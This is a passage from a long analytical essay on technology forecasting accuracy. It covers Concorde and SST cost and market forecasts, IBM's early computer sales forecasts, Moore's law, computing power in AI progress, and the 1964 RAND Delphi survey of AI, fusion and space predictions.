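Some outsiders judged the timetable better. In 1965 a Pentagon task force under the economist Stephen Enke called the European service dates "patently unrealistic" (Horwitch 1982, *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*). Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, also doubted the dates, but he predicted that the American supersonic transport, or SST, would be far more successful commercially than Concorde. The SST never flew. McNamara recognised optimism more easily in a foreign project than in his own country's, which is consistent with the planning fallacy.

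### The cost

A parliamentary answer in Hansard gives the successive estimates of Concorde's development cost, shared by the two countries:

| Estimate made | At the prices then used | At 1962 prices |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150 to 170 million | £150 to 170 million |
| 1964 | £275 million | £250 million |
| January 1970 | £730 million | £478 million |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million |
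| December 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million |

By March 1975 the estimate was £1,096 million (Hansard, 1975), about seven times the first figure, though inflation accounts for much of the rise. At constant prices, the 1973 estimate is about 3.6 times the original, almost the same overrun as Apollo's. Benn told Parliament in 1969 that the real increase came partly from design changes and partly from underestimating the time and effort required (Hansard, 1969).

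On the day of the announcement, one member of Parliament had taken the outside view, pointing out that the estimate for Seaslug, a naval missile, had grown from £1.5 million to £40 million, and that for another missile from £2.5 million to £50 million. Amery replied that his figures were the most realistic that months of research and argument could produce. "So were the others," said another member. The airliner's cost did rise, as the first member had warned, but the two missiles were extreme cases. Their estimates had grown at least twentyfold, and multiplying Amery's estimate by twenty would have given more than £3 billion, about three times the eventual cost.

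The governments also made it hard for themselves to withdraw. According to San José State University, the agreement set no maximum cost and had no provision for review or cancellation, and the British Treasury had unofficially tried to stop the project.

### The market forecasts

In 1967 forecasters told an International Air Transport Association conference that airlines would need 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. FlightGlobal reports that the British Aircraft Corporation, Concorde's British manufacturer, expected its own share to be "at least 250". American officials commonly forecast about 500 American ones by 1990.

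These numbers depended heavily on whether the aircraft could fly supersonically over land. The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which ran the American programme, assumed in many of its market studies that they could, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a case history on Princeton University's website. Enke's task force also forecast sales with some routes closed because of sonic booms, and expected only about 100 American SSTs to be sold by 1985.

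| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Delivered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline conference | 1967 | 1,250 of all types by 1978 | 14 Concordes | 1.1% |
| British Aircraft Corporation | 1967 | At least 250 Concordes by 1978 | 14 | At most 5.6% |
| American officials | Late 1960s | About 500 American SSTs by 1990 | None | 0% |
| Enke's task force, restricted routes | 1965 | About 100 American SSTs by 1985 | None | 0% |

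The count of 14 is slightly high, because a few Concordes entered service after 1978. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. Adding all 16 that were built would raise the first share to 2.4 per cent, a worse result than even the nuclear forecasts for 2000 had.

Airline reservations had made the market look real. By October 1966 airlines held 64 tentative places in the queue for Concorde, and 26 airlines eventually reserved 122 places for Boeing's SST, according to AirlineRatings' *The supersonic airliner that turned into a white elephant*. Juan Trippe, the head of Pan American, privately called his Concorde order "a sort of an insurance program" in case the American aircraft was late. Charles Tillinghast of TWA said in December 1966 that his airline would love to skip Concorde, with its "lousy seat-mile economics", but would have to buy it if the American SST fell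 further behind. He also said of Concorde, "it will fly, it will fly well", and he was right about both the aircraft and its economics, nine years before it entered service. Airlines were reserving aircraft partly because their rivals might, so the reservations were poor evidence of demand, much as reactor orders had been.

### Fuel and the jumbo jet

An aircraft in level flight needs enough thrust to overcome its drag, which equals its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. Shock waves add drag at supersonic speeds, so Concorde's ratio was only about 7, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747. Concorde's engines partly made up for this by turning about 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into useful work, against about 30 per cent for the 747's. For each tonne of aircraft, the fuel needed per mile was therefore

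(17 × 0.3) / (7 × 0.4) ≈ 1.8

times as much. Concorde also weighed more than twice as much per seat, so it burned roughly four times as much fuel per seat.

The larger American SST would have been more economical. Laurence Moss, an engineer who helped organise its opponents, told Congress that it would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat-mile, about twice as much as a 747. Between London and New York, that is about 85 extra gallons per seat. Airlines paid about 11 cents a gallon in the early 1970s, so the extra fuel would have cost around $9. At the 1981 price of about a dollar, it would have cost $85.

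Pan American and TWA, Concorde's most important foreign customers, gave up their options in January 1973, nine months before the oil embargo. The rise in oil prices that began late that year hurt supersonic airliners badly, but it can't explain the loss of those customers.

By then they were flying the 747, which Boeing had expected the SST to replace. Joe Sutter, who led the 747's engineering, recalled having trouble getting people to work on it. Boeing made its main deck wide enough for two shipping containers side by side, so it could carry freight once passengers moved to supersonic aircraft. The same width let airlines sell hundreds of cheap seats. Benn later told FlightGlobal that Concorde was inevitably small, and that with mass holiday travel the Airbus was bound to be the main airliner of the future.

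Faster airliners had nearly always replaced slower ones, so an outside view based on speed alone also supported the forecasts that supersonic airliners would succeed. But the jets that replaced propeller aircraft had lowered the cost per seat as well as the journey time. Supersonic airliners saved time but raised the cost per seat, so the earlier cases were a misleading guide.

### The Oklahoma City tests

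A sonic boom follows an aircraft throughout the supersonic part of its flight, across a strip of ground tens of miles wide. Amery told Parliament that if Concorde flew high enough, the boom would be small enough for it to cross land at full speed. President Kennedy was more cautious in his 1963 proposal for an American SST, which limited the boom at cruising speed to a pressure of 1.5 pounds per square foot. He expected "some scattered public reaction" at that level.

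The FAA tested that reaction in Oklahoma City. Between 3 February and 29 July 1964, military jets produced 1,253 booms there, about eight a day, starting at seven in the morning, according to AvGeekery. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot. University of Chicago researchers interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times, and *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reported the results. The interviewers hid the survey's purpose by asking about various local problems, according to News 9's *Mysterious 'Boom' Comes 50 Years After Infamous Oklahoma Sonic Boom Study*.

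At the end of the test, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. News 9 gives a figure of more than 90 per cent, which probably comes from an earlier round of interviews. Tolerance seems to have fallen over the six months, but the booms also got stronger, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to repetition. Residents made more than 12,000 complaints, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster.

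A large majority had accepted the booms, but more than a quarter had not, and the test was mild. The flights stopped in the afternoon, everyone knew they would eventually end, and the researchers thought people in Oklahoma City were less inclined to complain than most. Many residents also felt that complaining was futile.

Boeing's design then made the expected boom louder. Its swinging wings proved too heavy, and the aircraft grew from Kennedy's target of 350,000 pounds to 750,000. A bigger aircraft spreads its costs over more seats but makes a louder boom. An unnamed official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The boom's expected pressure rose to 2 pounds per square foot at cruising speed and 3.5 during acceleration.

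### Was the failure foreseeable?

Several people foresaw the poor economics of supersonic airliners before the work began. William Hildred, who ran the International Air Transport Association, warned in 1961 that the planes' high cost would cripple the industry, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. The Stanford Research Institute supplied market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, yet found "no economic justification for an SST program". Even the argument for Concorde, as FlightGlobal's *Supersonic Decision* summarised it in December 1962, was that such an airliner would certainly come "despite doubts about its commercial and economic wisdom".

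President Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969, and both were unfavourable. In one, technical experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending government support. Nixon continued the programme anyway, though his transportation secretary promised that the SST would not fly supersonically over the United States.

The Department of Transportation told Congress that the SST would be twice as productive as a 747, measuring productivity as speed multiplied by seats. Critics objected that this ignored its short range, fuel consumption, tiny cargo capacity and time on the ground. If a crossing takes a 747 seven hours and an SST two and a half, and each then needs two hours at the airport, the SST flies nearly three times as fast but makes only twice as many trips. If it has 300 seats and the 747 has 400, it carries only one and a half times as many people.

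Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against the SST. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, showed that most states would pay more in taxes for it than they received in contracts. Garwin said that an SST would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The House approved funding by only four votes in 1970, and the Senate rejected it that December. Both houses ended the programme in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars.

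The critics were wrong about some things, such as their fear that SSTs would litter the upper atmosphere with frozen vapour trails. As with the early AI sceptics, a list of their accurate warnings is weak evidence by itself. The fact that the government's own consultants and reviewers reached the same conclusion is stronger evidence. They could estimate fuel use, noise and fares from an actual design, whereas critics of AI in the 1960s had no design for an intelligent machine to examine.

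Concorde is the closest test of the critics' economic argument, and the result supports them. In January 1969 the British government thought Concorde should succeed commercially if the price was right and it kept its lead over Boeing's SST (Hansard, 1969). Although Boeing's SST was cancelled two years later, only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, put Concorde into service.

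In 2016 the Mercatus Center, an American research institute that favours free markets, argued that the 1973 American ban on supersonic flight over land had played a significant role in delaying new aircraft. That is plausible for small jets that could have served American domestic routes, but it is a weaker explanation for Concorde, whose best route, London to New York, was almost entirely over the sea.

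Forecasts of large markets continued after Concorde failed to sell. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* projected sales of about 400 improved supersonic airliners between 1990 and 2010. It assumed that someone could build an economical and environmentally acceptable one. Nobody did, so the forecast gets no score.

### Supersonic projects in 2026

No supersonic airliner is in service in 2026. The American company Boom Supersonic is designing one. In 2016 it planned to fly a small demonstrator, the XB-1, by the end of 2017. The first flight came in March 2024, so it took more than six times as long as planned. Aerion closed in 2021 without building its supersonic business jet. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that Hermeus, which is developing very fast aircraft, received permission in 2026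 to test its Quarterhorse.

The American ban on supersonic flight over land may soon end. An executive order of June 2025 required the FAA to repeal it by that December (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). The FAA published a proposal in July 2026, seven months late. It would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twelfth of the Oklahoma City average. Each operator would first have to show by measurement, modelling or other methods that it could meet the limit (Mondaq, *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land*, 2026). The public could comment until 17 August, and the ban applies until the FAA issues a final rule. The House of Representatives passed a bill with the same aim in March.

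One way to meet the limit is Mach cutoff, which Boom demonstrated with the XB-1 in February 2025. Sound travels at about 295 metres a second in the cold air at cruising height and about 340 in the warmer air near the ground, so a boom bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft flies slower than about 340 metres a second, the boom turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air, that allows a speed of about Mach 1.15. An ordinary airliner cruises at about Mach 0.85, so the cruise would take about a quarter less time, compared with roughly half for Concorde.

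Maharishi (2026) reports in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* that the change opens the way for jets that could fly from New York to London in three hours, the time Amery promised in 1962. But the existing ban on supersonic flight over land hardly affects that route. Manufacturers still need an engine and airframe that airlines can afford to run, and the FAA has yet to set noise limits for take-off and landing, which it aims to do by mid-2027.

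## Computer hardware forecasts that were too low

IBM's sales forecasts for its early computers were far too low, unlike those for Concorde, which were far too high. When IBM announced its 650 computer in 1953, its executives expected to sell about 50. The company installed nearly 2,000, according to IBM's history of the machine, for a delivered share of about 4,000 per cent. This forecast is evidence against a bias towards optimism that affected every field.

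### A handful of machines

Around 1950 the Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree listed Britain's computers as one in Cambridge, one in Manchester and one at the National Physical Laboratory. He supposed there ought to be one in Scotland, "but that's about all", according to LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree*. Vivian Bowden, who was trying to sell computers for the firm Ferranti, recalled two decades later that Hartree had told him three would do all the calculations the country would ever need. Hartree's exact wording is uncertain, but both accounts put the number at three or four. *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* reports that Turing's employers likewise thought one machine could serve "the whole country".

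Howard Aiken, who designed Harvard's wartime calculator, is a weaker example because he made no forecast of total demand. *An Unclear View of the Future* attributes to him a 1947 claim that six computers would meet the needs of the entire United States, and other versions give two, three or ten. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, checked the documents and found that Aiken once said one or two would suffice, but only for a special kind of use.

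Howard Aiken made a documented mistake in the mid-1950s, when he said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one for department-store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence" he had ever encountered. *Bessie*, a chapter of Paul Ceruzzi's *Reckoners*, quotes the remark. Cook's *Howard Aiken on the uses of computers, 1955* explains that scientists do long calculations on little data, while businesses do short calculations on a lot of it. That was a sensible point about design, but customers soon used the same computers for both. IBM meant the 650 mainly for scientists and engineers, but within an hour of receiving the first one, an insurance company was using it to work out commissions for 7,000 agents.

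### "Five computers"

The sample should exclude the famous remark, attributed to IBM's longtime head Thomas Watson Sr., that there was a world market for about five computers, because it has no fixed date and no source from the period. The IEEE Computer Society dates it to 1943 and marks it "probably apocryphal", while the Los Angeles Times (1997) dates it to 1947.

The number five probably comes from his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told IBM's shareholders on 28 April 1953 that the company had shown a paper plan for its 701 computer to about 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and had come home with 18. Five was therefore the number of orders IBM expected from one sales trip, for one model that rented for at least $12,000 a month. IBM's history of the 700 series describes a slower start, with ten orders by May 1952 and nearly 20 a few months later. In both accounts, demand was stronger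 than IBM had expected. According to *History of Computer Communications*, the company had to double the rent to cover its costs, and to Watson's "total amazement" customers paid it. IBM built nineteen 701s, one of which ran Dostert's translation demonstration (Brennek, 2026, *The machine that built IBM*).

### IBM's own sales forecasts

The 650 passed its forecast almost at once. By mid-1955 customers had more than 75, and a year later they had 300, according to History of Information's *The IBM 650 "Magnetic Drum Data Processing Machine"*. IBM also underestimated demand for the 1401, announced in October 1959. Customers ordered 5,200 in five weeks, more than IBM had expected to sell over the machine's lifetime, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM1401 FactSheet*.

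Like AT&T's forecasts for the Picturephone, these were a company's forecasts for its own products, but they were too low rather than too high. IBM's salesmen had incentives to sell punched-card equipment, which may have made them doubt the new machines. IBM also rented out most of its computers, so it would have lost money on any that nobody wanted. Its planners therefore had a reason to be cautious that people seeking public money did not.

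Forecasts published outside the company were much less cautious. Schnaars and Carvalho's *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, a 2004 study of the published record up to 1964, found that only before 1950 did experts fail to foresee the importance of computers. Expectations soared after that, but the forecasts escaped ridicule because sales also rose sharply. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises the study's three phases as pessimism in the 1940s, wild optimism in the 1950s and realism from 1958.

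The number of computers in the United States grew from about 100 in the early 1950s to 22,500 in 1965, according to TIME (2015), an increase of roughly 60 per cent a year. The Diebold Group's *Digital Computer Census* (1962) counted over 14,000 American-made machines at the end of 1961, including some with limited uses. Even a forecast that would have seemed bold in the early 1950s, such as a doubling every three years, would have put the 1965 total below 2,000.

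### Moore's extrapolation

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast for integrated circuits, which combine many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. He asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads a chip's fixed costs over more of them, but if there are too many, defects ruin most of the chips.

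A simplified calculation shows how this works. If each component has a small chance d of a fatal defect, a chip with n components works with a probability of about e^(−dn). If making a chip costs the same whatever is on it, the cost of each working component is proportional to

e^(dn) / n

This is lowest when n = 1/d, so halving the defect rate doubles the best number of components.

Moore had only five data points, running from a single transistor in 1959 to about 60 components in 1965. The number of components had roughly doubled every year, and he assumed it would do so for ten more years. Doubling 64 components ten times gives about 65,000 in 1975.

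The densest memory chips of 1975 came within about a factor of two of the 65,000 components Moore had predicted for that year. Ordinary commercial memory chips passed 65,000 components in about 1979, which gives a lateness ratio of 1.4. Moore was therefore slightly too optimistic, but his forecast of a thousandfold improvement was only a few years off.

In 1975 he said he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by about 1980. Part of the growth had come from layouts that wasted less space on the chip, and designers had little wasted space left to remove. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000 transistors and its Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, a doubling every 2.1 years.

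### Why the trend was easier to forecast

To predict when a computer would become chess champion, Simon needed to know how fast chess programs would improve and how far they still had to go. Moore needed only a rate of improvement, and he had measured it. He also didn't have to guess which invention would come next, because the trend combined many small advances by competing firms, and a failure at one firm hardly affected it.

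Chess became easier to forecast once people could compare programs' playing strength with the world champion's. In 1990 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in that strength and expected a computer to beat the champion by the end of the century, which Deep Blue did.

But extrapolation often fails. Forecasters who extended the growth in American electricity demand were badly wrong about nuclear power. According to *This Year's Model II* (2007), the writer G. Harry Stine extended a set of technological trends in 1961 and forecast faster-than-light travel in the 1980s and immortality for anyone born after 2000. Kurzweil did badly on broader questions. Luu, who graded several futurists, put his accuracy at 7 per cent, while Kurzweil had put it at 86. A trend in chess ratings is much better evidence about chess than a trend in chips is about how people will live.

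Moore's forecast is also famous because it held, and chip makers later planned their products around it, so it became partly a commitment. But doubting the trend also led to errors. *Don't Sell Tech Growth Short*, an eWeek column, revisits a forecast its writer gave to an audience in 1995 about what processors would offer in 2005. He had allowed for exponential growth to level off. The column says the actual value for money was almost 12 times better than he had forecast, but its own figures, seven times the work for 60 per cent less money, imply more than 17 times.

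### Stretch

IBM was far too optimistic about one of its own computers. In 1956 it agreed to build Stretch for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, aiming for at least 100 times the speed of its 704 by 1960. The machine reached Los Alamos in April 1961 and was only about 30 times as fast as a 704. IBM cut the price from $13.5 million to $7.8 million and stopped taking orders.

Stretch was supposed to gain much of its speed by starting several instructions before finishing the first. But it had to wait when an instruction needed a result that wasn't ready, and undo work when it had wrongly predicted which part of the program came next. The designers underestimated how much time this would waste.

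| Forecast | Made | Amount forecast | Outcome | Delivered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, orders for the 701 from one trip | Early 1950s | 5 | 18 | 360% |
| IBM, sales of the 650 | About 1953 | About 50 | Nearly 2,000 | About 4,000% |
| IBM, speed of Stretch compared with a 704 | 1956 | 100 times | About 30 times | About 30% |
| Moore, components on a chip in 1975 | 1965 | 65,000 | Within a factor of two | About half or more |

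In whole years, Stretch's delivery has a lateness ratio of 1.25. A rival company, Control Data, roughly reached the promised speed in 1964 with its 6600, which was about three times as fast as Stretch. That gives the speed forecast a ratio of 2.0. Stretch was the fastest computer in the world until the 6600, and IBM reused many of Stretch's ideas in later machines.

The planning fallacy is consistent with both Stretch and Moore's forecast, because Moore was forecasting an industry rather than his own project. It explains IBM's sales forecasts less well, since IBM was forecasting sales of its own products. But sales depend on customers, so a planner can't estimate them by adding up a list of tasks.

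### Fast computers and late intelligence

Early AI forecasts were too optimistic, although fast-improving hardware should have made them too pessimistic. Even people who expected much better computers, as Turing did, set their dates too early. Either researchers did not know how to make a computer think, or they needed far more computing power than even the optimists imagined.

John McCarthy wrote in the 2000s that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough for AI, if only people had known how to program them. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been arguing since the 1970s that computers were too slow.

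Progress in computer chess supports Moravec's view. A program that Alex Bernstein and his colleagues wrote for the IBM 704 in 1957 considered seven moves at each of four steps, which gave about 2,400 final positions in eight minutes, or five a second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second, some 40 million times as many. That increase takes about 25 doublings, or one every 19 months over forty years. To achieve the same increase within Simon's ten-year forecast, speed would have had to double every five months. Better search methods also helped, so speed doesn't account for all of the improvement.

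Moravec estimated the computing power needed for general intelligence by comparing the retina with computer vision programs. He judged that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion. He noted that most AI programs through the 1970s and 1980s ran on computers that performed about a million instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach brain level in the 2020s, and by 2022 a video game graphics card could do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. His hardware forecast was about right, though his estimate of the brain's computing power is very rough.

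Evidence since 2012 has strengthened the case that computing power matters to AI progress. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate in a leading competition was 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. The basic design dated from the 1980s, but the team had two fast graphics cards and more than a million labelled pictures. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the prediction error of language models fell smoothly as computing power grew, by roughly 11 per cent for each tenfold increase. This gave AI researchers a measured trend like Moore's, although in text prediction rather than intelligence.

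Training the 2012 network took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Control Data's 6600, which performed about three million operations a second, would have needed some 5,000 years. AI researchers could therefore not have used the method in 1967 even if they had known it. McCarthy could reply that a method needing far less computation might exist. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did find that by 2019 researchers could match the 2012 result with 44 times less computation, but even that version would have taken the 6600 more than a century.

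Other results since 2012 support McCarthy. Programs for the board game Go ran on much faster general-purpose computers than any available in 1997 and still lost to professionals, because Go has too many possible moves to search and nobody could write a good rule for judging a position. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, while examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. It had learned to judge positions by studying human games and playing against itself. That learning took a great deal of computing, but faster computers had not been enough without a suitable learning method.

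Moravec's figure also left out most of the computation needed for learning. Training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A machine running at Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second would need about a hundred years to perform that many.

The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, but a lack of computing power probably caused more of the delay. A 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI found that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months, but that growth in computing power had contributed more to the overall improvement. Researchers also gained a different kind of understanding from the one Simon and Newell had looked for. They mostly learned how to train large networks, and they still can't fully explain how those networks solve a problem.

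The early AI researchers might still have set their dates too early even if they had known how much computing power they needed. Fusion researchers had Lawson's figure from 1955, but Cockcroft's forecast three years later was far too early.

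## One 1964 survey that covered AI, fusion and space together

The AI, fusion and space forecasts scored so far came from different people, who chose their own wording, dates and audiences. Some of the differences between the fields may therefore have nothing to do with the technologies. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), the RAND survey that Time described in 1966, removed much of this variation by asking groups of experts about all three fields in the same months and by the same procedure. Its charts list 136 possible events, most of which nobody quotes today, so it includes forecasts that never became famous.

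### The Delphi method

The survey used the Delphi method, the anonymous, multi-round procedure that Firschein's team later applied to AI products. RAND researchers had developed it around 1950. In an early experiment for the US Air Force, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the last, but nobody could tell whether they had become more accurate.

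*Delphi* (2016), a short account of the method, describes anonymity and feedback between rounds as the method's two essential elements. Respondents don't know who else is taking part, so an eloquent or famous expert can't sway the others in person. *Delphi* calls the 1964 report the first published study of this kind, though Dalkey and Helmer had published an article on the bomb experiment in 1963.

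Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND, 7 were RAND consultants and 40 came from elsewhere. The respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists and 5 writers, and Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part. The survey had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. The science panel considered fusion, and the automation panel considered intelligent machines. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, between mid-1963 and early 1964.

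The first questionnaire asked the science panel to name inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. The researchers condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, each respondent gave the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. The researchers used these answers to calculate the year by which each person thought an item had an even chance of arriving, then reported the median year and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the third round they asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain them, and in the fourth they passed on the minority's reasons and asked for new dates.

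The median forecast for repairing hereditary defects by altering genes moved from 1993 to 2000 in the third round and stayed there in the fourth. The middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1989–2015 and then to 1990–2010.

### Eleven forecasts and their outcomes

The table takes the items closest to the AI, fusion and space forecasts scored earlier and adds three from the science panel for comparison. Gordon and Helmer state some dates in words and show others only as bars in charts. The charts list events in order of median date, so an event's neighbours limit when its own median can fall. The Moon landing, for example, comes between satellite communication (1968) and the inspection of satellites by astronauts (1970). The table's ranges and latest years for medians come from such neighbours or from the researchers' sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000. All the ratios are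 calculated with years counted from 1964.

| Forecast | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication | 1968 | 1967 to 1970 | 1969 | 1.25 |
| People land on the Moon and return | 1968 to 1970 | In chart only | 1969 | 0.8 to 1.25 |
| Permanent lunar base | By 1984 | In chart only | Open | At least 3.1 |
| People land on Mars and return | By 1990 | In chart only | Open | At least 2.4 |
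| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980 to 2000 | Open | At least 2.8 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 | 2023 to 2026 | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| Translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | In chart only | About 2016 | 3.5 to 5.2 |
| Widespread robot services, including housework | 1979 to 1990 | In chart only | Open | At least 2.4 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987 to 2000 | Open | At least 2.4 |
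| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983 to 2000 | Open | At least 2.1 |
| Repair of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 1990 to 2010 | 2000 | 1.0 |

The satellite forecast came true in July 1969, when the Intelsat network first covered all three major oceans. The gene repair forecast required only feasibility, so it counts as met in 2000, when French doctors reported that gene therapy had given infants with a deadly inherited disease a working immune system. The fusion forecast counts as met only when fusion supplies power, because the researchers described it as "a source of new energy" in their sketch of the year 2000. If the National Ignition Facility's 2022 result counted instead, the ratio would be 2.6.

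The science panel also forecast computer translation between 1971 and 1975, but it did not say how good the translation had to be, and computers could already translate badly in 1964. The automation panel's version required correct grammar. A fair date for that is 2016, when Google moved its translation service to neural networks and most of its sentences became grammatical. The robot item covered refuse collection, sewer inspection and "household slaves". Robots do inspect sewers and vacuum floors, but few homes have one that does general housework. A lenient scorer could accept the first popular robot vacuum cleaner, released in 2002, which would give a ratio of 1.5 to 2.5.

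The IQ forecast is fairly easy to score because the choice of date barely changes the ratio. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. ChatGPT couldn't read the diagrams in the rest of the test, but newer systems can. The ratio is 2.3 if the event happened in 2023 and 2.4 if it happened in 2026. If it still hasn't happened, the ratio will be at least 2.4.

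### AI beside the other fields

The median ratio in the table is at least 2.4, and the AI items don't stand out. The forecasts for fusion, weather control and general immunisation were all about as far off as the one for the IQ machine. Translation has the highest ratio, but its due date is among the least certain. Part of the similarity is arithmetic, as in the earlier comparison of Simon and Cockcroft, because several of these events were due around 1990 and are still open, which gives them similar ratios.

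Accuracy varied more within space than between the fields. The panel was right about the Moon landing and nearly right about satellites, but it expected a permanent lunar base by 1984. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space experts agreed remarkably closely about events in the next 15 years, and attributed this to the firm timetable the experts expected to keep. The same people, answering the same questionnaires, did well only where a funded programme existed.

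Fame can't explain much of the error on fusion. The anonymous science panel allowed 22 years for it, hardly more than the 20 Cockcroft had allowed in 1958, so his forecast was fairly typical of informed opinion. The comparison is weaker for AI because the automation panel allowed 26 years for a machine that could score highly on a written test, while Simon allowed 20 for machines that could do any human work, a much greater achievement.

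The survey shows that AI, which critics say is always twenty years away, was not the only field where forecasters expected success in about twenty years. Half of the automation panel's events had median dates within about 20 years. The figure was also about 20 years for space, and 25 for science. The questionnaires may have encouraged such forecasts, since they covered roughly fifty years and people tend to avoid the ends of a scale.

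The planning fallacy does not easily explain these results. Most members of a broad science panel were not fusion researchers, yet they guessed far too early, whereas people in the thesis experiments who forecast somebody else's work guessed too late. The panel may have taken its dates, and with them the optimism, from the people doing the research. Or people may be optimistic about technology in general, which the experiments with students didn't test.

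Alternatively, the respondents may have assumed generous funding. Only the weapons panel addressed this openly. It gave separate dates for ordinary funding and for a crash programme, and for more than half the weapons it expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. Nobody asked the science panel for separate dates, so its fusion forecast has no budget condition and counts as a miss.

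### The cautious dates

Three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90 per cent confident of each event. For events with an even-chance date no later than 2000, this was typically 1.8 times as far away:

(90 per cent year − 1964) / (50 per cent year − 1964) ≈ 1.8

Fusion's even-chance date was 22 years away. Multiplying by 1.8 makes that about 40 years, which gives 2004. For the IQ machine, 26 years becomes about 47, which gives 2011. Neither had happened by then. The multiple was between 1.6 and 2.0 for the middle half of the items. Using 2.0 moves the dates to 2008 and 2016, which are still too early.

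Any event with a lateness ratio above 1.8 therefore probably missed its cautious date as well. Eight of the eleven did, according to the table's readings. If the experts had judged their confidence well, we would expect about one. The eleven are not a random sample, and one cause, such as slower growth in research budgets, could have delayed several at once, but eight misses are still far too many to explain by chance.

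How much the experts disagreed was a poor guide to how wrong they might be. On average, the middle half of the answers ran from two thirds of the median wait to five thirds of it. That pattern would have given a range of 1981 to 2007 for the IQ machine. The actual range was 1984 to 2000, so the panel agreed more closely than usual even though nobody knew how to build such a machine.

### How the IQ question changed

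The item began as a question about computing machines "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". At least a quarter of the automation panel said this would never happen. For the third round, the researchers replaced the question with one about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2025.

In the last round they added that "comprehend" referred only to behaviour. The machine had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, whether or not it understood them in any deeper sense. They also passed on a minority's argument for an earlier date, that researchers would solve general pattern recognition within twenty years. The median moved to 1990, and the upper quartile fell from 2025 to 2000.

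Gordon and Helmer presented this as an example of how clearer wording could improve agreement, but the clearer question produced a less accurate forecast. With the third-round median of 1995, the ratio would be 1.9 to 2.0 instead of 2.3 to 2.4. A quarter of the third-round answers were 2025 or later, which turned out to be about right, but the range published after the final round reflected little of that caution.

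It isn't clear why the dates moved. The wording became easier to satisfy, the respondents saw one another's reasons, and the panel grew from 15 to 19 people between the two rounds. The researchers admitted they couldn't separate such causes for other items either. The forecast date for using drugs to change personality moved even further, from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983.

The full wording in the questionnaires also clears up two puzzles from the scoring rules, both of which would be scored wrongly from the summary alone. In their sketch of the year 2000, the researchers shortened the AI item to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", the phrase that Muehlhauser found hard to score. Deep Blue, the chess champion, doesn't qualify under the original wording because it couldn't read English. The other puzzle was the rocket weapon that seemed to have existed since the bazooka of 1942. The weapons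 panel meant a cheap weapon firing silent plastic projectiles that a soldier would light with a match.

### How far to trust the survey

More than half of the respondents worked for RAND or advised it, so they probably shared many assumptions. Each date also came from a small group. In the final round, 23 people answered the science questionnaire, 19 the automation one and 18 the space one. Many respondents took part in only some of the rounds, and 42 per cent of the automation panel answered only one of the four questionnaires.

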